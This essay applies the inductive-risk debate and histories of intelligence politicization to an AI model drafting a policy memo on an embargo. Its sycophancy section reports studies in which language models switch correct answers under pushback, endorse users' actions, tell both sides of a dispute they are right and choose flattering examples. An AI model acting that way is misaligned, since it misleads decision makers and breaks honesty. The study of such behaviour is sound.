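The simplest version of the tanker problem has two possible mistakes. Let F be the loss from a false alarm, which includes sending naval escorts for nothing and making the minister less likely to believe the next warning. Let M be the loss from a miss, which is the harm from a seizure that a warning would have prevented. Let p be the probability of a seizure, and suppose that correct warnings and correct silence cause no loss.

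If the assistant warns, it makes a mistake only when no seizure happens, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it stays silent, it makes a mistake only when a seizure does happen, so the expected cost is pM. It should warn when warning has the lower expected cost:

(1 − p)F < pM

F < p(F + M)

p > F/(F + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of M to F. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm (F = 1, M = 9), the threshold is 1/10, or 10 percent. If a miss is four times as bad (F = 1, M = 4), it is 1/5, or 20 percent. The 15 percent chance of a seizure therefore justifies a warning in the first case but not in the second. Both cases use the same evidence and differ only in how bad harm to the tankers' crews and owners is judged to be compared with bothering the minister.

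Institutions already use very different thresholds. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Kent's complaint that analysts warn too often amounts to a claim that they set F too low.

The formula assumes that a warning prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a fraction r, the threshold rises to F/(F + rM). With F = 1, M = 9 and escorts that would stop half the harm, the threshold is about 18 percent, so the assistant should no longer warn at 15 percent. If the minister already knows about the danger or can do nothing about it, r is close to zero and a warning does little good.

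The same arithmetic applies when the assistant leaves out the hospitals. Suppose they have a 60 percent chance of losing power. Under the formula, not mentioning this makes sense only if F is at least 1.5 times rM. So the assistant must have treated an unnecessary sentence as worse than an unmentioned blackout, or assumed that the sentence would make little difference. The second may be reasonable if the minister has already discussed the hospitals with aid agencies. But in either case, the assistant has made a judgment that a reader of the memo would not know about.

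### Jeffrey's answer: report the probability

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and let other people decide how to act on those probabilities.

His main example is a batch of polio vaccine. A doctor wants to know whether it is safe enough for a child, and a veterinarian whether it is safe enough for a pet monkey. The same probability that the batch is free of live virus might justify giving it to the monkey but not to the child. If the scientist then declares the batch safe or unsafe, the answer will be wrong for one of them. Adopting the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. If the scientist reports the probability instead, each can make the right decision.

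This is a good solution for the tankers. The assistant should replace "no significant risk" with "a 15 percent chance that the government will seize tankers". A minister who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm can then send escorts, and one who thinks it is only four times as bad can leave the escorts in port. Jeffrey's argument is even stronger for an assistant that serves several ministries, since the shipping and finance ministries may have different thresholds.

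However, reporting probabilities doesn't settle what to include. An embargo could have thousands of consequences, and an assistant that listed them all with percentages would bury the consequences for hospitals deep in the report. It has to leave most of them out, and the cutoff for inclusion is another warning threshold. Jeffrey's scientist has two clients already asking about a specific hypothesis, but the minister hasn't asked about tankers and won't know to ask unless the assistant mentions them.

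Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities. He argued that finding that the probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, so the scientist still has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. If the assistant analyzes the tanker question in three ways, gets 8, 15 and 22 percent, and reports 15, it has decided that 15 is close enough.

Douglas agrees with Rudner that estimating uncertainty moves the value judgment back a level but doesn't remove it. Jeffrey addressed this point at the end of his 1956 article, although Douglas writes that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics had not. He answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

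Rudner's point matters less for a working assistant than it seems to. High stakes are a reason to keep checking the estimate or to report the spread from 8 to 22 percent, but not to report 22 percent when the evidence favors 15. More checking is worth little unless it could move the estimate across a threshold that somebody cares about. Deciding when to stop checking depends on values, but the estimate can still come from the evidence.

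Expressing probabilities in words brings back some of the difficulty. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for policy advisers, based on the form in which they have to communicate their results. Under Directive 203, for example, an analyst whose evidence supports anything from 15 to 25 percent has to choose between "very unlikely" and "unlikely" or explain why neither fits. An assistant can avoid much of this by giving the range in numbers.

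### Douglas's two roles for values

If values will enter the analysis anyway, the assistant needs a limit on how they may influence it. In *Values in Science*, Douglas distinguishes a direct role for values from an indirect one. In a direct role, a value is itself a reason for a choice, as when a scientist rejects an experiment because it would make primates suffer. In an indirect role, a value helps determine whether the evidence is sufficient, given the consequences of a wrong conclusion.

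Douglas accepts a direct role for social and ethical values when scientists choose projects and methods and decide how to use results, but only an indirect role when they interpret evidence. Otherwise, wanting something to be true would become a reason to believe it.

Douglas's best-known example is a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats the contaminant dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumors. Over the next 14 years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Calling too many doubtful slides cancerous would lead to needless regulation, and calling too few would leave people exposed. Douglas thinks scientists should consider these consequences when deciding how sure to be before labeling a slide, but that disliking regulation is not an acceptable reason to label one benign. An industry-sponsored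 review in the 1990s made dioxin look less potent, and its results helped weaken water standards in Maine.

In the embargo case, a value plays a direct role if the assistant lowers its estimate of the chance of talks from 25 to 15 percent because it disapproves of the embargo, and this makes the estimate worthless. The same concern plays an indirect role if the assistant checks hospital fuel stocks twice because a mistake could lead to deaths.

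The distinction is hard to enforce because nobody can see another person's reasoning, and scientists don't always know their own. Douglas proposes looking at how they respond to new evidence. A scientist whose conclusions never change either has extreme views about which mistakes matter or is using values in place of evidence. Either way, others have reason not to rely on those conclusions. The same test suits an AI assistant. If someone adds solid evidence to the notes that the hospitals have six months of fuel in reserve, and the assistant still writes that they would probably lose power, it is basing that claim on something other than evidence.

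Douglas also objects to scientists leaving others to consider the consequences of their research, because the people doing it may be the only ones who know where it could go wrong. Before the first atomic test in 1945, a few physicists realized that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe worked out that the chance was negligible. Hardly anyone outside Los Alamos could have thought of the question. An assistant that comes across the hospitals while modeling fuel supplies may be in a similar position, which argues for letting it mention them, but not for letting it decide how much the patients matter.

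### Betz and the hedged claim

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that advisers should keep social and ethical values out of their findings altogether, because elected institutions should set a society's goals, not a handful of experts. Betz argues that advisers can do this by weakening a claim until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt. They can give a range, state that an outcome is possible, or put a disputed assumption into an if-clause. He thinks his opponents wrongly assume that advisers must choose between plain hypotheses such as "dioxin causes cancer" and "it doesn't".

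Betz imagines a "frank scientist" who tells policymakers that nobody can reliably forecast the effects of their options. The scientist lists the consequences that are consistent with current knowledge and leaves the policymakers to decide how much risk to accept. His real example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance for report authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding and suggests what kind of statement suits each. Authors can give a full probability distribution at the highest level, but at the lowest they may only be able to report that a process is poorly understood.

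This is good advice for an AI assistant, which can produce "15 percent" as easily from thin evidence as from solid evidence. If it has only one old report on the target country's navy, it should write that seizures are possible and that the evidence doesn't support a reliable figure.

But Betz also wants hedged findings to be as certain as facts like "coal burns", and few useful forecasts about a foreign cabinet can be. "Talks may or may not begin within six months" meets his standard but doesn't help the minister. "About 25 percent, and probably between 15 and 35" could be wrong, but the minister can act on it. Deciding how far to hedge means weighing usefulness against the risk of error, so inductive risk still applies. Betz also leaves the argument from thick concepts unanswered, and he says the charge that value-free advice can do social harm needs more investigation.

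Betz's if-clauses, which make findings conditional on stated values, work better. He notes that Douglas also favors this approach. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, similarly recommends that advisers identify social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and work out several policy packages that serve different goals. For the embargo, that means one package for the best chance of talks and another for keeping hospitals open. The adviser still decides which goals get a package, so the minister should be able to add one.

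### What is left of "keep to description"

"Keep to description" fails as a ban on all value judgments, because an assistant can't decide what to examine, what to mention or when to stop checking without some view of what matters. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel discusses a more modest version of the ideal, in which scientists avoid significant value judgments "as much as possible". This version can become a workable rule for an assistant.

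The strictest rule is that the assistant never lets values change an estimate. It may work harder on a question because lives depend on it, but it reports what the evidence supports. It uses plain words wherever they preserve the facts, and gives probabilities instead of calling a risk significant or negligible. If its advice depends on a goal, it names the goal. The decision maker or their representative sets the cutoff for mentioning a risk, and the assistant states that cutoff in the memo.

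Under this rule the draft would become:

> The government imports most of its fuel by sea. The chance of talks within six months is 25 percent with an embargo and 20 percent without one. Three ministers have said publicly that they will reject any concession. Hospitals would probably lose power; exempting their fuel would lower the chance of talks to 22 percent. There is a 15 percent chance that the government will seize tankers. This memo omits risks below 10 percent, or below 1 percent if many people could die.

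The two cutoffs in the last sentence correspond to treating a miss as 9 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A minister who thinks those ratios are wrong can now change them. Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be this open and precise about the value judgments they make. The new memo still contains some value judgments, including the decision to look into hospitals at all, and it still does not address whether the embargo is right.

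## When the adviser bends to the decision maker

In the revised memo, the embargo has a 25 percent chance of bringing talks. A minister who has already promised the embargo to parliament may not like that figure and has several ways to get a higher one. Some are proper, which makes politicization from above hard to prove.

### Proper and improper requests

Davis (2003), in *Analytic Professionalism and the Policymaking Process*, lists nine ways officials respond to an assessment they dislike and approves of six. Officials may reach their own conclusions, ask analysts to look again, question their confidence, request the opposite case, change the question, or consult outsiders. They may not force analysts to change a judgment, misstate how confident the analysts are, or attack their competence in the press to protect a policy.

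Davis allows so much because officials answer for the decision and because they read odds differently from analysts. Davis notes in *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* that "unlikely" usually means odds of about three to one against. An analyst hears that and moves on to the next question, but an official with a policy to advance may think a one-in-four chance is worth pursuing. The minister who sends back the 25 percent estimate may therefore be sincere.

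Officials seldom ask analysts to revise welcome findings. They also want more proof when a finding is unwelcome. Davis recalls an official who told an analyst that the evidence for one such finding wouldn't win a murder conviction. Davis warns that repeated requests for revision can push a conclusion closer to the officials' policy than the evidence justifies.

An assistant's analysis can bend to the decision maker without anyone being dishonest. Suppose an assistant redoes the embargo analysis from scratch each time and is equally likely to arrive at 15, 25 or 35 percent. Its average, 25 percent, is right. The minister rejects any answer below 30 and keeps the first one above it. A single attempt produces 35 percent a third of the time, but the chance of getting it at least once in four attempts is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80 percent. A human team would resent doing the work four times, but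 an assistant can do it in an afternoon. A reader who sees only the last version won't know about the others.

Each kind of pressure leaves a different trace, and each trace can have an innocent explanation.

| Pressure | What to look for in the record | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct order | An edit or instruction that changes a judgment without citing evidence | The editor was correcting an error |
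| Repeated questioning | Several requests for revision, all after unwelcome answers | New information arrived in between |
| Selective use | Public statements that drop the dissents or likelihoods in the original | Secrecy rules kept them out |
| Self-censorship | Abandoned drafts, missing caveats, subjects that analysts stop covering | More urgent work came up |

### The Gates hearings

In the fall of 1991, the Senate Intelligence Committee's hearings on Robert Gates's nomination as CIA director centered on self-censorship. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA expert on the Soviet Union, accused Gates of slanting analysis to suit William Casey, the agency's director for most of the 1980s. One example was a 1985 paper that made the case for Soviet involvement in the shooting of Pope John Paul II and neglected the case against. Gates denied the charge, and other colleagues defended him.

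The CIA had reviewed that paper internally in 1985. The reviewers blamed the problem less on instructions from Casey or Gates than on managers a level or two below, who were trying to satisfy what they thought the two men wanted. If the reviewers were right, there was no order for the senators to find. Jennifer Glaudemans, another former analyst, told the committee that politicization was "like fog", which nobody can nail to a wall but still affects how people behave.

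The Senate confirmed Gates by 64 votes to 31. The testimony didn't establish that he had ordered anyone to change a conclusion, which would have been hard to show if his subordinates were guessing what he wanted. In 1992 the CIA created an ombudsman for politicization so that analysts could complain to someone outside their chain of command.

### The Iraq estimate

In October 2002 the National Intelligence Council wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that it found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce or pressure analysts into changing their judgments on Iraq's weapons. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reached much the same conclusion in 2005, but added that analysts had worked in an environment that didn't encourage skepticism.

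Paul Pillar, who led the council's work on the Middle East at the time, thought the inquiries had used the wrong method. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), he argued that asking analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms would catch only the crudest politicization. He compared the pressure on analysts to a strong wind that always blew in one direction, and thought people could bend with it without noticing. Officials kept asking about links between Iraq and al-Qaida, but Pillar says nobody in the administration asked him for a broad assessment of any aspect of Iraq until a year into the war. Congress, not the administration, requested the weapons estimate.

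The political scientist Joshua Rovner says the problem starts outside the intelligence agencies. As Curlee summarizes his book *Fixing the Facts*, a leader oversells a policy, stakes personal credibility on a threat, and then needs the intelligence to match. The timing of the Iraq estimate fits this account. Vice President Dick Cheney said publicly in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, about five weeks before the agencies finished the estimate.

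Selective use is the best documented part of the Iraq case, because readers can compare the classified estimate with the published version. In the classified estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau was not persuaded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, and Energy Department experts doubted that some aluminum tubes were meant for enriching uranium. The version published that month left out the dissenting agencies' positions and many of the phrases that marked claims as judgments, so the public got more confident conclusions without any analyst having to change theirs.

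It is harder to blame pressure for the underlying mistake, the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The CIA's ombudsman told the Senate committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency. But much of the questioning concerned al-Qaida, and there the CIA largely kept to its view that an operational relationship with Iraq was doubtful. On weapons, officials and analysts already agreed, so neither had much reason to challenge the other. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had these weapons. Pillar and Rovner explain the lopsided questions and the lost caveats well, but analysts under no pressure would probably have made much of the same error.

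### The Tren de Aragua assessment

The council's work on Tren de Aragua is unusually well documented because several people described internal emails to reporters. The council finished its first memo on February 26, 2025, concluding that Venezuela's government did not control the gang. On March 15 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act and declared that the gang was acting at that government's direction. The New York Times reported the contradiction five days later.

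On March 24, Joe Kent, chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, asked the council to "rethink" its assessment. Reuters' *US official's email on gang assessment sparks concern* (2025) quotes him as wanting an assessment that "reflects basic common sense". He conceded in the same email that Venezuela's government might not be specifically directing the gang. Gabbard's office called the story's timeline "false and fabricated".

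In the New York Times, Savage, Barnes and Haberman report a more damaging email from April 3, in which Joe Kent asked for rewriting and more analysis "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS" (Gabbard or the president). He also wanted more on the Biden administration's border policy, and wrote, "I understand some may view this as political, but it's not." Michael Collins, the council's acting chair, accepted some of his edits.

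*What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out a more innocent reading of the request. A month had passed since the first memo, and interviews with detained migrants might have given analysts new evidence. Joe Kent's defenders similarly say that he wanted to show more of what the agencies knew. A request for either reason would have been proper. But the reason given in the April 3 email was that somebody might use the document against the president, which has no bearing on whether its conclusions are true.

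The pressure did not change the main conclusion. The second memo, the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (April 7, 2025), describes the gang as a loose collection of small cells and calls it "highly unlikely" that they coordinate migrant smuggling on a large scale. In a passage quoted by the Miami Herald, the council says the Venezuelan government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and isn't directing its operations in the United States. It gives three reasons: Venezuelan police treat the gang as a threat, the government has an uneasy relationship with armed groups in general, and the gang is too decentralized to command easily.

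The memo also records a partial dissent from FBI analysts, who agreed with the main conclusion but thought that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies. Most other agencies did not find the intelligence behind this view credible, since it relied on what migrants said in custody. CSIS points out that agencies tend to overvalue information they collected themselves, so the FBI's dissent was not surprising. Unlike the published Iraq paper, the memo let readers see who disagreed and why.

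According to Savage and colleagues, Joe Kent was pleased with the second memo and ordered it declassified. The government released it on May 5. The memo still contradicted the president, and on May 13 Gabbard removed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. The legal question behind the memo remains open. In August 2026, an appeals court dismissed a case about the deportations without ruling on the president's use of the act, as ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026) reports.

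If the only test of politicization is whether a conclusion changed, the Tren de Aragua memo passes, as the Iraq estimate did in the official inquiries. But the dismissals came after the memo was finished, so they could only affect later work. Curlee treats retaliation as a type of politicization and says its effects include "warnings never delivered", which no one can look up in an archive.

### The administration's account

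The administration says it is removing politicization and that Collins and Langan-Riekhof were examples of it, but its explanations have varied. Gabbard's office told the Associated Press that the two opposed Trump, but gave no examples. Officials cited whistleblower complaints that Collins was "deliberately undermining" the president's agenda, according to Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* (2025). A year later, an intelligence official told Reuters that the two had a history of politicizing intelligence and had created a toxic workplace, which the official said a workforce survey had documented. That report, the Miami Herald's *Exclusive-Top US spy agencies feud over turf, mission*, says the official provided no evidence.

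These are different accusations. A workplace survey could justify replacing a manager regardless of what the council wrote about Venezuela. Opposing the president's agenda shows bias only if that opposition affected the analysis, and nothing in the declassified memo looks like advocacy. The memo includes the FBI's dissent and explains what evidence would change the council's judgment.

The administration's broader complaint is better supported. In a fact sheet, ODNI described the agencies as "plagued" by leaks, politicization and weaponization, and announced the closure of two units that it accused of adding partisan priorities to intelligence. CIA director Ratcliffe, quoted by Just Security, referred to "well-documented politicization" by "bad actors in the past". In February 2026 the CIA retracted or revised 19 older products that he considered biased. Even Curlee, a severe critic, accepts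 that Ratcliffe's review of the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election found real problems, including a rushed schedule and the use of a disputed dossier over senior analysts' objections, but she adds that a bipartisan Senate inquiry upheld the assessment.

Each side now accuses the other of politicization, and the accusers' motives are little help in judging whether they are right. It's more useful to ask what changed in the text, what reason someone gave for the change, and what happened to the writers. In the Tren de Aragua case, all three answers point to pressure from above.

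### What surveys of analysts can show

Self-censorship leaves little on paper, so agencies ask analysts about it. In 2015, analysts at US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, complained that their superiors were making the campaign against the Islamic State look more successful than it was. In that year's survey of analytic objectivity, 40 percent of the command's respondents said they had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the previous year. A Republican task force in the House of Representatives published the figure in 2016 and concluded that the complaints were justified. The Pentagon's inspector general also investigated but in 2017 did not substantiate the most serious allegation, that senior officers had falsified intelligence.

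Both findings can be true. A survey records what analysts believe happened to their work, and an analyst may mistake a fair edit for distortion. Davis warns of a "cry wolf" danger if analysts allege politicization whenever they lose control of a conclusion. But an investigator needs proof of a superior's intent, and that proof is rarely available. A figure as high as 40 percent is good evidence that something was wrong at the command, though it is weak evidence of the specific problem.

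The CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity also surveys staff every year. The Atlantic's Shane Harris reported in July 2026 that the number worried about political influence on analysis had risen significantly since Trump returned to office. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes his article at length. Several people described the results to Harris anonymously, but the agency has not published them. The survey was voluntary, and it isn't clear how many people answered. The reported increase is therefore fairly credible, but outsiders can't tell how large it was or whether the most worried employees were the most likely to respond.

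Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026) also reports that respondents mentioned the president's habit of misrepresenting intelligence in public and said Gabbard had stripped dozens of serving and former officials of their clearances. The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say* quotes Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, who told Reuters that analysts are "hesitant to write on topics that they think might be controversial". This is a direct claim of self-censorship, though it comes from a political opponent of the administration. One could test it by counting papers on sensitive subjects before and after the dismissals.

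Complaint channels also miss some people. In a 2021–22 survey by ODNI, 63 percent of respondents across the agencies knew what their agency's analytic ombuds did, and 88 percent of those knew how to reach that person, so about 55 percent of respondents knew both. A low number of complaints could therefore mean that little is wrong, or that nearly half the analysts wouldn't know where to complain.

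### Sycophancy in AI models

An AI assistant has no security clearance to lose, but it can still change its assessments to suit the decision maker. Davis's definition of a politicized assessment covers deliberate slanting, and also unintended distortion if careless work has a similar effect on the result. We can therefore apply the definition to an AI assistant without deciding whether the assistant has intentions.

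Sycophancy comes at least partly from training. Developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people like being agreed with. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analyzed such ratings and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

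In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues (2025) tested the equivalent of an official who sends an estimate back. They asked three models mathematical and medical questions and then objected to the answers. The models switched to agree with the objection in 58 percent of cases. The switch corrected a wrong answer in 44 percent of all cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 15 percent (the figures are rounded). The corrections show why Davis wants officials to be free to ask for another look, and the new errors are what he feared from repeated requests. An assistant that never changed its answer would avoid those errors but would also miss the corrections, which were more common.

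*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 11 models with human answers to requests for personal advice. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Some test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them.

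They then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. Some participants imagined themselves in a conflict described in writing and read either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic response. Others discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of a model. Those who got sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again. The version published in Science in 2026 adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, and reports nearly the same gap between models and people, 49 percent.

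The last result matters most for a government because an agency that chooses its assistant by asking officials which one they like could easily end up with the most flattering one. However, quarrels with friends and relatives are very different from decisions about embargoes, and Reddit users may judge strangers more harshly than a professional adviser would. Officials also have staff who can contradict the assistant. The models in the first study are more than a year old, so its percentages shouldn't be read as rates for current models.

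In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng and other colleagues ran a related experiment that is closer to analysis. They described the same moral conflict to models from each side in turn, and in 48 percent of cases the models told both sides they were in the right. Two ministries on opposite sides of the embargo could likewise ask the same assistant and both come away encouraged. Rival ministries don't always compare memos, so they might not notice the contradiction.

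### Would a ban on cautions help?

These experiments could be read as a reason for an assistant to avoid value judgments altogether. Much of what Cheng and colleagues measured was value judgment, since telling people they acted well is as much a moral verdict as telling them they acted badly. A rule against both would prevent some of this flattery. A rule against only normative cautions would make things worse, because the assistant could still write that the embargo is "a proportionate response" but not that it may be wrong.

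Even under the stricter rule, the assistant can please the minister in many ways. It can raise its estimate of the chance of talks from 25 to 35 percent, or leave out the tankers. It can also say that exempting hospital fuel would reduce the embargo's effect by "more than half" or by "just three points", whichever the minister would rather hear.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested how much harm an AI can do just by selecting which examples to show. They had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule behind sets of three numbers with the help of an AI agent. Ordinary model behavior held back discovery and raised people's confidence about as much as instructions to be sycophantic did. When people instead got examples drawn without bias from those that fit the rule, they discovered it five times as often. This is because examples chosen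 to fit a person's guess keep fitting it even if the guess is wrong. The task had no moral content, so a ban on moral comment would have made no difference.

Chandra and colleagues reach a similar result with a mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). Their simulated user updated its beliefs perfectly but could still become confident of something false, even when the chatbot could make only true statements. Warning the user about sycophancy did not eliminate the problem. Real officials are less consistent than the simulated user, but they can also ask someone else.

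A norm of silence can also make flattery harder to notice. Suppose an assistant that is allowed to give cautions warns a hesitant minister about the hospitals but doesn't warn an eager one. Anyone who compares the two memos will see the difference. If cautions are forbidden, the same tendency may show up only as an estimate shifted by a few percentage points or a missing sentence. The ministers may even trust these memos more because they look neutral.

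None of these experiments compared an assistant that may give cautions with one that may not, so they don't show that allowing cautions makes an assistant more honest. A sycophantic assistant would tend to drop its caution for the minister who most needed it and offer one to a minister who already had doubts and wanted them confirmed. An agency would have to compare the two kinds of assistant itself before deployment, using the same evidence each time and changing only the minister's apparent preference. It would have to check the estimates and omissions as well as the warnings.

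## When the adviser's own values enter the analysis

An assistant that gives an eager minister and a hesitant one the same memo on an embargo isn't flattering either of them. But the memo can still be slanted, because the assistant or the analyst working with it may already have leaned for or against embargoes.

### Politicization from below

The political scientist Richard Betts points out in *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007) that politicization can come from below as well as from above. Analysts have political views, which can affect what they study and conclude, often without their noticing.

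Suppose an analyst estimates the chance that an embargo will lead to talks within six months. Three of twelve past embargoes did, which gives 25 percent. An analyst who dislikes embargoes might exclude two of the successes because those governments were ready to negotiate anyway, leaving one success in ten, or 10 percent. One who likes embargoes might exclude four failures in which smugglers kept the fuel flowing, leaving three successes in eight, or about 38 percent. Each exclusion is defensible, but people look harder for reasons to exclude the cases they don't like, and they stop looking when the answer seems right.

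Pressure from superiors sometimes leaves evidence such as an email, but an analyst's own bias may leave none because he wrote what he believed. Colleagues who review the draft may catch the bias if their views differ from his, but probably won't if they share them. Accusations of bias are also easy to abuse, since a minister who dislikes an estimate can always say that the analyst disliked the policy.

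### Team B

In 1976 a panel of outsiders accused the CIA of this kind of slant. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the agency's estimates understated the threat from Soviet nuclear forces. George H. W. Bush, then CIA director, let outside panels study the same secret evidence and write competing estimates. The panel remembered as Team B, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims. One member was Paul Wolfowitz, who complained almost twenty years later that analysts were hiding policy bias.

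Team B argued that analysts took a benign view of Soviet aims because they assumed that Soviet leaders reasoned like Americans. Many American officials thought nobody could win a nuclear war and were willing to settle for rough equality in weapons, so analysts expected Soviet leaders to think the same way. Team B said the analysts counted missiles carefully but neglected what Soviet officers wrote about war. It concluded that the Soviet Union wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

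The criticism of method had merit. Analysts tend to assume that an opponent thinks as they do, an error they call mirror-imaging. In the 1960s they underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build. Soviet officers also wrote about nuclear war as something to prepare to fight.

However, some of Team B's own estimates were badly wrong. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the real number. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy could track submarines by means other than sound, and treated that lack of evidence as a hint that such a system might already exist. By that reasoning, finding nothing could never count against the theory. A 1989 CIA review found that the agency's own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its nuclear forces, so on that question the agency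 was already erring in the direction Team B wanted to push it.

Team B's report stated that its members were drawn from analysts known for "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. Their disagreement with the CIA therefore couldn't show which side was biased, and nobody convened another team with a milder view. An agency that finds its AI assistant too soft on hostile governments could repeat the mistake by telling it to assume the worst. It would learn more by running the question under both the milder and the harsher assumption. If the estimated chance of talks is 25 percent under one and 24 under the other, the assumption hardly matters, but if the figures are 40 and 10, the minister needs to see both and know why they differ.

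### The papers the CIA withdrew

Fifty years later, a review by the same board, now called the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, led to another charge of bias. The board examined CIA papers from the previous decade, about 300 according to New York Times reporting summarized by Hoodline (2026), and flagged 19. An internal review led by Michael Ellis, the deputy director, agreed that all 19 fell short. In February 2026 the agency retracted 17 and revised two. It released redacted versions of three.

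| Published | Title | President at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | "Middle East-North Africa: LGBT Activists Under Pressure" | Obama |
| July 2020 | "Worldwide: Pandemic-Related Contraceptive Shortfalls Threaten Economic Development" | Trump |
| October 2021 | "Women Advancing White Racially and Ethnically Motivated Violent Extremist Radicalization and Recruitment" | Biden |

In its announcement, the CIA said the 19 papers broke tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations, but it didn't identify the faulty passages. IANS's *CIA Retracts 19 Intel Reports for Bias* reports more specific objections from a senior official, who called one 2021 assessment "a prime example of how CIA analysts should not be spending their time" and said it implied that traditional motherhood was a danger to society. The official also objected that two papers relied on material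 from advocacy groups and their allies, including Planned Parenthood and the Human Rights Campaign.

Checking a paper's sources is reasonable, but citing a source with a stake in the subject doesn't prove that the paper is biased. Planned Parenthood has a stake in how much governments spend on contraception, and a foreign defector has a stake in what he tells the CIA. In both cases the analyst should tell readers about the stake and look for a second source.

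Critics and defenders also disagree about whether the papers recommended policies. C-Fam, a conservative group that opposes abortion, says they recommended more money for reproductive health services and quiet promotion of LGBT rights. Brian O'Neill, who used to review the President's Daily Brief before it went out, read the same three papers and found that they drew implications "without telling anyone what policy to adopt", as he wrote in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*. Readers can check this by looking in the unredacted text for sentences such as "donors should provide more funding".

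In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile (2026) defends the paper on women in violent extremism. He notes that it discusses supporters of National Action and the Nordic Resistance Movement, two groups the first Trump administration named in its 2018 counterterrorism strategy, so the subject wasn't a Democratic invention. He also thinks events have supported the paper's forecast that women were taking on newer roles in propaganda and recruitment. In 2025 an American court sentenced Dallas Humber to 30 years in prison for her part in the Terrorgram Collective, a white supremacist network. She had narrated its propaganda and coached a Slovak teenager who later carried out a deadly attack at an LGBTQ venue in Bratislava.

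The Humber case answers well the complaint that the subject didn't deserve analysts' time. It's weaker evidence that the paper was unbiased, because one case can't show how common such women are, and a biased analyst can still be right. Stabile is less convincing when he infers the motive for the retraction from racist material that other departments posted online.

Former officials told the New York Times that the papers only reflected the priorities of past administrations, Fox News reports. That explanation fits the papers from 2015 and 2021 better than the one from 2020. The first Trump administration had proposed cutting foreign aid for family planning, so a paper on contraceptive shortages probably wasn't written to please it. Judging by the title alone, an analyst may have chosen the subject out of personal concern, or the pandemic may have caused a shortage with economic effects worth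 reporting.

### The review of the Russia assessment

Outsiders learned more from the CIA's 2025 review of a different paper, the January 2017 assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. Betts points out in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* that the assessment did not say Trump's campaign had colluded with Moscow, although people have since confused the two claims.

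Ratcliffe gave the review to career staff, who examined how the agencies had produced the assessment. According to the CIA's announcement (2025), they found that some analysts had less access than others to the most secret material, that the National Intelligence Council had been pushed aside, and that agency heads were too involved. The last two faults suggest interference from above rather than bias among analysts. O'Neill adds that the reviewers judged the assessment's tradecraft strong overall and did not reject its main finding, though Ratcliffe described the episode as manipulation.

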